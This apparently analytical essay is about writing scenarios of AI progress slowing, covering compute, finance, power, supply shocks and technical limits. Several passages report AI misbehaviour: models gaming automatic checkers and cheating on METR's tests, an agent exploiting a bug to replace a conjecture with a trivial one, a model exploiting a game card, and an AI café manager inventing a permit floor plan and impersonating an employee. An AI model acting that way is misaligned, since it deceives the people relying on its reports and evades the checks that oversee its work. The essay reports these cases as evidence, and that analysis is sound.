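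CFG also ruled out an escalating US–China AI race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not see AI as a top security priority without runaway gains. It excluded futures with neither automated research nor a reliable way to align very advanced AI as well, because alignment would matter less in them. Taken literally, the two rules delete 192 of the 256 combinations without automated AI research and none of the 256 with it. Many of the deleted combinations would have made similar stories, so the real loss is smaller than these counts. But "Open Frontier", with slow progress, rival US and Chinese blocs and a conflict over chips, comes close to a future that CFG ruled out.

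This process produced "Plateau", the slow scenario in CFG's *The future of AI*. It begins in mid-2025 with better reasoning models and the first useful agents. Developers then run short of good training data. They train agents with automatic checkers that grade the agents' work, but the agents learn to fool the checkers, and each new field needs its own checker. Investment dries up as trade tensions rise. By late 2026 progress has levelled off, and companies concentrate on making models smaller and cheaper. In early 2027 the leading developer, the fictional FrontierAI, makes a last attempt with five times more compute than any public model has used.

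The story then splits into two endings. In "A bright winter", the new model is only slightly better and AI stocks collapse, but people keep finding uses for existing AI, and by 2029 it is an ordinary, widely available tool. In "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt succeeds. A rival releases a comparable open-weight model within months, a research group removes its safeguards, and criminals use the modified model to attack businesses and local governments. This ending is a poor choice for testing a plan against a lasting stall, because frontier AI makes a large jump in it.

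CFG wrote the scenarios year by year. Scenarios with similar early years shared the same opening until an event separated them. CFG sent drafts to experts in September 2024, held structured feedback sessions that November, and took further comments until April 2025. It also quantified each scenario. In "Plateau", growth in the compute used for the largest training run starts at 2.5-fold a year and then slows sharply, whereas in the fastest scenario it starts at 3.5-fold and slows much less.

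The 20 experts came from academia, civil society and government. CFG left out people with direct ties to industry to limit commercial influence, which has been a concern with earlier scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of Shell's scenarios, argues that the company used them strategically to answer arguments from oil-producing countries and from the Club of Rome, a group known for warning about limits to growth. Some of CFG's reviewers had worked on other scenario sets. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland worked on *AI 2027*, and Hobbs and Docherty worked on the OECD's set. Hobbs also advised GO-Science. Because of this overlap, agreement among these sets is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

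Contrary to "Plateau", progress had not levelled off by late 2026, and GO-Science reported that June that investment in AI had expanded significantly. But coding agents did become routine, as the scenario described, and models did learn to cheat on tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's. The obstacle CFG identified was real, but so far it has slowed progress less than CFG expected.

### A single dated story

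Some writers tell a single story instead of using the grid. They start from the current state of AI and move forward a few months at a time, making each event follow from earlier ones. *AI 2027* takes this form, as does Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which CFG drew on for its own work.

Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) wrote *A Medium Scenario* in response to a call from the *AI 2027* team for alternative timelines. The scenario, published on a blog in June 2025, shows what amateurs can do without workshops or a budget. It opens with the last Moon landing, in 1972, when people expected much more from space travel than they got. In the scenario, AI slows partly because training models to reason step by step brought a burst of easy gains that could not be repeated, and partly because tariffs raised the cost of data centres by more than 13%. By spring 2027, about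 4% of people are still smarter than the best models, and AI research is still hard to automate.

The scenario still includes large changes. AI agents are good enough for most office work, and by summer 2027 companies have almost stopped hiring for it. Teenagers spend 55% more time on social media than before AI-generated feeds arrived. The scenario assumes that reliability and the ability to do long tasks are nearly solved, and that progress slows in what the authors call intelligence. By METR's measure, this would not be a slow scenario. The scenario's account of AI research also looks doubtful already, given the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic.

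A dated story suits a slowdown with a definite trigger, such as a blockade that stops chip exports, because the order of events then matters. Stocks of chips run down, planned training runs slip, and users feel the effects later. Bishop and colleagues describe a useful technique called trend impact analysis, in which the writer estimates when the event first changes the trend, when its effect peaks, and when the effect levels off, along with its size at the last two points. Dates also make a story easy to check, as they did with "Plateau".

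A story's weakness is that it follows only one path. If it depends on five events in a row, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all five is only about 33%. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true exactly as written, however convincing it sounds.

### Working backwards

In backcasting, the last method, the writer describes a future state, asks what must have happened just before it, and repeats the question until she reaches the present. Bishop and colleagues give an example from NASA, where John Anderson asked engineers to imagine a one-day trip to Jupiter. The engineers listed the technologies the trip would need, then what those technologies would need, until they reached research they could begin straight away. The point was to stop them from proposing only small improvements on what they already had.

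GO-Science recommends backcasting from a future the government wants. The method works equally well for a future that people find hard to believe, which makes it useful for slow scenarios during a boom. People who reason forward from 2026 assume the recent trend will continue. If they start from a stall in 2030, they have to think about what would cause one.

Suppose that in December 2030 the best AI still can't finish tasks that take a person more than two working weeks. At the current rate, AI will reach that level around March 2027, so progress would have to stop almost immediately. Developers would have to stop adding compute or gain nothing from it. Researchers, even with AI helping them, would have to find almost no better methods for nearly four years. The same would have to be true of every leading developer in the United States and China, because one breakthrough anywhere would end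 the stall.

Wack tested a list like this when he examined a Shell scenario that assumed plentiful oil. He called it the "three-miracles" scenario because it needed three very unlikely things at once. For the first, Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of yielding enough. If the regions were independent, the chance of success in just three of them would be below 3%.

A stall in AI seems implausible if each developer and each input has to fail separately, but less so if one cause could stop them all. The leading developers use similar methods and data, so they could all run into the same technical limit, and most of them depend on chips made in Taiwan. A writer describing a stall should therefore look for a shared cause and defend it. A milder slowdown is much easier to justify, because some developers can keep making progress as long as the frontier as a whole moves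 more slowly.

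## Slowdown from limits on money, chips and power

Compute is the easiest place to find a shared cause, because the leading developers all get theirs through much the same chain. Revenue from customers lets developers sign long leases for computing power, and cloud companies and lenders pay for the data centres on the strength of it. The data centres need electricity and chips, and the chips come from a few factories, known as fabs. If one link stops growing, compute can't keep growing for long. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. The loop could run backwards if AI disappointed its customers.

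### How fast compute is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

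These figures count new chips, not the total in use, which would keep rising even if sales stopped growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world total tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips.

Leading developers are growing faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

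### Lead times

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow even if investors stayed keen on AI. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousand times as much would cost around $10 trillion, with no guarantee of a return. Investors are more likely to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold each time, than to spend that much at once, so that they can check the returns from each step before paying for the next.

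How long they wait depends on the lead time, which runs from planning a new AI system to putting it into use. Lead times grow with scale because each scale brings a new obstacle:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
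| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From these figures, the article derives a rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. (It later gives the figure as eight months and acknowledges that it could be four.) It applies the rule to OpenAI, which then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

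The delay is five years, even though a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases away, because the extra waiting adds up as the company grows. Over the decade, OpenAI's compute would grow an average of about 1.5-fold a year. The rule applies to a developer's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share of it.

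The authors list several reasons why they might be wrong. Investors may not need to wait for a product if benchmarks get better at predicting what AI will earn. Builders can also beat the typical one to two years, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. A government could speed up construction further with an AI version of the Manhattan Project. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and robots and AI planning tools might one day make building faster. The authors still expect a slowdown, though perhaps a smaller one than their best guess.

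The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026. OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the article. The argument's weak point was its assumption that investors would wait, since they committed huge sums before seeing the returns on earlier investments. Anthropic also avoided some of the building time by renting the whole of Colossus 1 from xAI, a rival.

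Renting from a rival doesn't add to the world's supply of chips, however, and chip factories take years to build. If a chipmaker approves a new one in December 2026, it will probably not produce chips in quantity until 2031. Chipmakers therefore have to decide how much to build years before they know what demand will be, and if they build too little, money alone can't fix the shortage quickly.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

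Leading developers' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply for a while because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta probably brings the total to just under half. The rest runs open-weight models, smaller developers' models, and systems for tasks such as recommending videos.

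Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. If all five developers grew that fast, starting from just under half of the world total, they would need every AI chip in the world by about the spring of 2028.

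After that, leading developers' compute could grow only as fast as the total supply. For it to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise frontier compute would grow more slowly, but it would still grow, because even flat spending adds chips every year and chips keep improving.

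If world compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, OpenAI and Anthropic would run out of chips to take over sooner, after about 20 months of quadrupling their own compute annually. A scenario writer can use this delay to separate a slowdown in the chip industry from a later one at the frontier. In 2026 the delay is still fairly long, but each year of rapid growth shortens it.

### Power

AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity kept roughly tripling each year, OpenAI alone would need about 51 gigawatts by the end of 2028, on the scale of what all the world's AI draws today.

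OpenAI expects its power capacity to grow more slowly. It forecasts capacity in the "low double digits" of gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, capacity growth would slow to about 2.5-fold a year. Compute would grow somewhat faster because newer chips do more work per watt.

Large US power plants have typically taken two to six years to build. Meta expects its Hyperion data centre, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts, to be ready in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. Developers can shorten the wait by building several smaller sites at once. Anthropic is doing this with several partners at five sites of 168 to 430 megawatts each. But sites with a large power connection are scarce, and a developer that has used the easy ones may have to wait for new power plants. A power shortage could therefore plausibly cause a slowdown from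 about 2028, and the shortage would probably ease region by region as plants opened.

### The longest useful training run

Developers have also increased training compute by making training runs longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Run length is limited because a long run ties the developer to the chips and methods it had at the start, and a rival that starts later with better ones can catch up.

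A simple version of the calculation takes a fixed release date and asks how long before it training should begin. If the run lasts L years, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, then

effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−gL)

The first factor increases with the length of the run, and the second decreases because a longer run uses older technology. Their product is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold a year for the same money. So g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the longest useful run is about 8.6 months. If the recent trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

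If training compute has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, with longer runs contributing a factor of 1.4, growth would fall to about 3.2-fold once runs stopped getting longer. The loss would be lasting but moderate, and developers could make up for it by training on more chips. By the same formula, if algorithms improved at twice the usual rate, as they might with AI doing much of the research, the best run length would fall to under five months. Shorter runs can therefore result from faster progress, so they are not enough on their own to show a slowdown.

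### Revenue, cash and debt

According to You and Bye, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Revenue can't keep growing this fast for long without transforming the economy. If it tripled every year, AI revenue would match the size of today's world economy in about six years.

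OpenAI is showing early signs of strain. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed to roughly $600 billion of future compute, a sum that makes sense only if revenue about doubles each year. Fortune (2026) had reported in February that OpenAI itself expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, which would require growth of only about 60% a year from $50 billion. Two months of flat revenue is only weak evidence of a slowdown, but those commitments would be in doubt if revenue stayed flat for a year.

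Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the cloud companies that build most of the data centres, was growing about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing 23%. It projected that spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026, with Alphabet reaching that point in early 2027 and Meta later that year. Both reached it sooner. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning that they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Of the five companies it covers, only Microsoft did not.

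These companies remain profitable and can borrow. But if their spending and cash flow were equal in late 2026 and kept growing at those rates, spending would be nearly twice cash flow by late 2028. The companies would then have to cover almost half of their spending with savings, loans or money from new shareholders.

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also committed over $3 trillion to future leases, equipment, buildings and energy, according to a Bloomberg count described in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leases that have not yet started make up $1.3 trillion of this, and some run for 30 years. The total includes some spending unrelated to data centres. Commitments this large make a sudden stop in 2027 less likely, but they would also hurt the companies more if revenue fell short.

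So far, lenders have been willing to cover the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt funding data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan in November 2025. Most of the money, $34.5 billion, pays for Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promises to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the debt Broadcom backs. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

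Anthropic has since raised money from shareholders too, through a record share offering of about $81 billion in November, the Associated Press reported. By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute. The offering would cover about two years of compute at that rate, or about one year if spending kept quadrupling.

The main weakness in these arrangements is that the guarantees could fail just when lenders need them. Google and Broadcom promise to pay if Anthropic or its landlord can't, but both earn money from AI, so a slump that hurt Anthropic would probably hurt them too. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, calls such deals "shadow borrowing" because most of the obligations are not on the companies' balance sheets. It warns that a shock could spread if borrowers struggled to refinance, private lenders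 pulled back or suppliers had to honour their guarantees. Epoch AI's case study covers a company whose revenue rose about fivefold within months of the first deals, and nobody yet knows how lenders would treat one whose revenue had stalled.

### If spending stops growing

Compute growth could slow without any crash. The 2025 forum post *Slowdown After 2028* considers what happens if AI companies reach the most that anyone will pay. It estimates that the compute of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. Spending grew 2.35-fold a year, and the rest of the growth came from chips that did more for the same money. If spending kept growing at that rate, a leading training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. According to the post, investors might just manage the first sum, but not the second unless AI had become a transformative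 commercial success.

Once spending levels off, the computing power of training systems can grow only as chips improve, by about 1.4-fold a year. It would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until about 2050. According to the post, developers will also run short of natural text around the time spending levels off.

One commenter replied that this overstates the slowdown, because chipmakers would cut their large profit margins and keep expanding production. The commenter expected growth of about 1.56-fold a year. The author answered that lower margins would help only once and would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

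The $140 billion system now looks affordable, as Meta alone plans to spend up to $145 billion in 2026 across all its projects. The $770 billion system still looks unaffordable. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives analysts' consensus forecast of capital spending by the largest cloud companies, which rises from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. One $770 billion system would take about two-thirds of the 2030 total.

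Mainstream analysts therefore expect the levelling-off that the post describes, but a year earlier. Their recent forecasts have been too low. The Next Web (2026) reported that the consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July. If forecasts for 2028 are too low by a similar margin, the boom could last a year or two longer than they suggest. A slowdown around 2029 is still plausible, because each doubling of a trillion-dollar budget is much harder to pay for than the last.

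### A market correction

Existing chips remain available when share prices fall. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors were worried about AI spending, but the data centres already running were still running the following Monday.

A deeper and longer fall would affect compute in stages. New borrowing would become more expensive within weeks, and companies would postpone projects they had not yet started. Equipment already on order would keep arriving for a year or more. For Anthropic's chips, for example, lenders expect to pay out about $24 billion in instalments by the summer of 2027. Total compute would keep rising even after deliveries fell.

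A rough calculation shows by how much. It starts from 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, after a year in which the total tripled, and assumes that sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025. Chips then improve by 30% a year for the same money, as Epoch AI estimates they have in the past, and nobody retires old ones. The table gives the growth of the world's AI compute in each year:

| Spending on chips from 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
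|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales stay on trend | 2.6-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Follows the analysts' consensus | 2.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Halves, then stays there | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| No new chips at all | None | None | None |

In a severe crash that halved spending, the world's compute would still grow by about 40% a year. Under the analysts' consensus forecast, which includes no crash, compute growth by 2029 is the same as it would be if spending were frozen at its 2026 level.

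The effect of a crash on the frontier depends on which companies lose money. If weaker AI companies fail, their creditors will sell or rent out their chips. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026 because of strong demand, and they would probably fall in a crash. A leading developer with loyal customers could then buy more compute than before. A crash would slow the frontier only if it hit the leading developers themselves, either because customers left or because lenders refused to fund them. OpenAI, with commitments many times its annual revenue, looks more exposed than Google, which has other businesses to support its AI work.

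If confidence returned two years after a crash, new data centres would take another one to three years to open. A slump that began in 2027 could therefore hold back compute from 2028 until the early 2030s.

### A supply shock

A war or blockade around Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading developers' chips, would slow growth much faster than a financial slump, which would take years to have a smaller effect. Chip deliveries could stop within weeks. Data centres usually install new chips within about three months, so growth in the world total could fall from 2.6-fold a year to almost nothing in a few months, as in the last row of the table.

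If OpenAI and Anthropic began with a fifth of the total compute, they could in principle still grow their share fourfold a year for about 14 months by taking over everyone else's chips. In practice they would get far fewer of those chips, because other owners would want to keep what they couldn't replace, and governments might reserve chips for the armed forces or essential services.

The length of the shock depends on whether the fabs survive. After a short blockade, production could resume within months, and developers would probably recover much of the lost progress. If the fabs were destroyed, replacing them would take at least the four to five years in Epoch AI's table, and probably longer, because every chipmaker would be competing for the same specialised equipment. Most of that equipment comes from the Dutch company ASML, and delivery already takes 12 to 18 months. Of the causes described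 here, this is the strongest for a stall that lasts until 2030, because it would affect nearly every leading developer at once and more spending could not quickly reverse it.

Export controls are a weaker cause of slowdown. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which holds back Chinese developers. But those chips can go to American data centres instead, so the frontier won't necessarily slow, and American developers could even speed up slightly. Controls would slow the frontier if they cut off a leading developer, or if a country such as China retaliated by withholding materials that all chipmakers need. A writer who relies on export controls should say whose progress slows.

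### Earliest dates and durations

The dates below are rough judgements, based on the figures above, of when compute growth could begin to slow noticeably, not of when it probably will.

| Cause | Earliest date | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs stop getting longer | 2027 | Permanently, though more chips could make up for it |
| Shortage of power or data centres | 2028 | Two to six years, easing region by region |
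| Leading developers run out of chips to take over | 2028 | Until world supply grows faster |
| Market correction | 2027 for new orders, 2028 for installed chips | Two to five years |
| Spending levels off without a crash | 2028 | Decades, unless AI revenue takes off |
| Shortage of fabs | 2028 | Four to five years from the decision to build more |
| Taiwan blockade | Any time, with effects within months | Months if the fabs survive, five years or more if they don't |
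| Export controls that reach leading developers | Any time | As long as the controls last, or until substitutes appear |

AI progress would slow later than compute growth, because developers take time to learn how to use the chips they already have. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. On that estimate, a scenario in which limited compute markedly slows AI before 2029 would need a supply shock or a slump that had already begun.

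## Slowdown from technical limits

Developers could keep getting money and chips and still find that each new model brings a smaller improvement than the last. A scenario of this kind needs recent evidence, because several limits that looked convincing in 2025, and a few from the summer of 2026, no longer held by that December.

### Training data

Language models start by learning to predict text, a stage called pretraining. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly, while the computing power used for training grows exponentially. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

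A developer that runs short of new text can train on the same text several times, but eventually the model memorises it instead of learning general patterns. More chips then bring little benefit. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes the result, often called the data wall, as a plateau in performance despite longer training.

Researchers have found several ways to get more out of limited text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites work that made repeated data much more useful by discouraging memorisation and combining several models. Developers can also have AI write new training text. This can make models worse if they just learn from their own output, but it works better when the new text stays close to a human source.

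The strongest reply is that models now get much of their training from practice. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report on AI beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly Google DeepMind researchers, note that the later stages of training have begun to use at least as much compute as pretraining. Many of these stages rely on artificial practice tasks, and developers can generate more tasks with more compute. A model can also spend extra time improving its answers, which then become training data for the next model. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go in a similar way. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a data shortage could slow progress but probably wouldn't stop it.

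Larger models were also still improving results in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos, reportedly about five times the size of its predecessor, delivered six months' worth of progress in three months on the company's own index. A general shortage of text is therefore a weak explanation for a stall. Shortages in particular fields are a more plausible one. In medicine, for example, data are scarce and a computer often can't check the answers.

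### Answers a computer can check

This kind of practice is called reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful ones. The method works best when a computer can score the attempts, for example by running tests on code. It is much harder to apply to a business plan, whose results may take a year to appear and may still not show whether the plan was good.

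How much AI's skill at code and mathematics carries over to other work is an open question. If little does, AI could become superhuman at programming and remain mediocre at running a small company. If a lot does, more practice on code and mathematics might be enough to reach human level at both. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin calls this one of the main disagreements between people who expect superintelligence around 2028 and people who think it is at least 15 years away. The leading developers may know the answer from their own experiments, but he had found nothing published.

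Models can also learn to fool the checker, as they do in CFG's "Plateau". Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. Others soon copied it, although some protested and tried to alert the organisers. Better models may find more of these loopholes, and people will struggle to check superhuman work by hand.

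Mathematics shows how far the method can go when the checking is reliable. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin was impressed, but in July he was still surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. By November, AI had helped prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and show that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

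These results show that AI can do more than repeat or lightly rearrange what mathematicians already know. They provide much less evidence about whether skill on checkable problems carries over to other work, because a computer can check a proof line by line. If reinforcement learning worked extremely well on checkable problems and poorly everywhere else, AI would still have produced these proofs.

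### Learning on the job

A new employee gets better with experience, but a model normally stops learning when its training ends. During a job, it can keep new information only in its limited working memory and in any notes it writes. If that doesn't change, AI may never master work that depends on months of familiarity with one company or one set of customers.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) seemed to confirm this weakness. Epoch AI had models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, as many as 30 times while taking notes. Their scores stayed flat, and they kept making the same tactical mistakes and tried few of the available decks. Advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of a possible 21, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

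Within three months, the results had changed. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives when it had ten games instead of two, and other leading models gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra outscored the median human. It also got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. The learning still seems shallow, since giving earlier models 18 games instead of ten had made little difference. An outside audit argued that the test's set-up limited the models' performance, so they may be able to learn more than these results show.

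The reversal was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The best models scored under 1% when ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the test, released it in March. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% on a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Some of the apparent inability to learn was therefore a memory problem, which developers can fix without inventing a new kind of AI.

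Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even when it succeeded. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Neither test measures whether AI can learn a job over six months, which is very different from learning a game in an afternoon.

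### Running a shop

Some of the clearest evidence of what AI still can't do comes from a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put AI in charge of both, where it hires staff, orders stock and deals with officials. Wiblin reports that by the summer of 2026 the café had sold about $10,000 worth of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Its AI manager had ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, invented a floor plan for a permit application, and impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence. The shop's balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

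Many human owners also lose money in their first months, and nobody ran a matching café with a human manager. Both businesses opened and served customers, which would have been hard to imagine AI doing two years earlier. The shop's main weakness was strategy. Its AI manager handled daily operations reasonably well but did almost nothing to work out what sort of business would make money.

Other tests also show models doing better on tidy tasks than on whole jobs. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of well-defined professional tasks, AI graders preferred Claude Fable 5's work to a human expert's more than 95% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, which gives a model thousands of disorganised files and about a month of work, the same model met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks.

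AI also shows signs of rapid progress on messy work. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business that starts with $500, the best models' final balance rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. The test's designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Another year of tenfold growth would take AI past that, but two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the winning strategy in the simulation is odd. All of these results also come from models older than GPT-6 Astra, so a writer who uses the café as evidence should check its latest bank balance first.

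### Reliability

Even rare mistakes add up over a long job. If a job has 100 steps and the system gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. Small improvements in reliability, or the ability to notice and fix mistakes, can therefore make a large difference to which jobs AI can do alone.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability on questions most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote 136 groups of four similar questions and had each model answer every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated that these models would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers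 in a row, about 86% of the time on average.

AI does worse on the exam than it would on a random sample of easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working with pen and paper answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on 16 answers in a row.

The best model's errors are also more predictable than random errors would be. GPT-6.2 Astra got about 2% of answers wrong. If those mistakes were spread randomly, it would answer correctly 16 times in a row about 70% of the time. It did so 92% of the time, because it tended to get the same few questions wrong every time. Asking again hardly helps with such errors, but an employer can learn which tasks not to give the model. For the average model in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions it always got wrong and half from questions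 it got wrong only some of the time.

About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, usually by miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. Longer reasoning helps much less with these mistakes. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its 16-in-a-row score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

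For other kinds of work, developers can afford to pay for more reliability. Wiblin argued in January 2026 that longer reasoning was making AI too expensive. He changed his mind after Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of a human's. A company could therefore spend about 30 times as much on an important task before a person became cheaper, although the extra reasoning wouldn't always help much.

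Reliability is also improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra missed the 16-in-a-row standard on 17% of groups, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released later the same autumn, missed it on 8%. In a scenario, unreliability could plausibly delay the unsupervised use of AI in 2027. If unreliability is still the main obstacle in 2030, the writer should explain why the improvement stopped.

### Robots

A developer can run thousands of copies of a coding agent overnight, but a robot learning to load a dishwasher has to practise in real time with real plates. Simulators let robots practise faster, and developers can use more compute to give them more practice. But a simulator has to predict what happens when a gripper squeezes a sponge or a wet glass slips, and a robot that learns from bad predictions will fail in a real kitchen. Robots also need the visual skills that *Humanity's First Exam* found weakest. In about one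 in six of the failures it examined, something in the picture was partly hidden, and objects in a crowded sink usually are too.

Slow progress in robotics wouldn't necessarily slow the rest of AI, since programming and mathematics don't require a body. But it would protect many manual jobs and limit how much AI could speed up the construction of data centres and chip factories. A scenario should therefore include a separate description of how capable robots are.

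### Research that has to wait for experiments

Better algorithms could make up for many of these problems, and AI now helps to find them. But testing new ideas takes chips, so it is unclear how much faster research can go if the number of researchers grows much faster than the supply of compute.

The field's history gives some reason for doubt. One researcher told Wiblin that work that took a machine-learning PhD student a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely because of shared code. Yet the overall pace of progress stayed roughly constant over that decade. Anthropic's research staff also grew from tens to thousands without its research speeding up comparably. Both examples fit the view that compute is the bottleneck, but they also fit the view that new ideas keep getting harder to find. Because developers added researchers and chips at the same time, their past growth is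 not evidence of what adding researchers alone would have achieved. Epoch AI argued in November 2025 that the debate rested on unreliable data and needed proper experiments.

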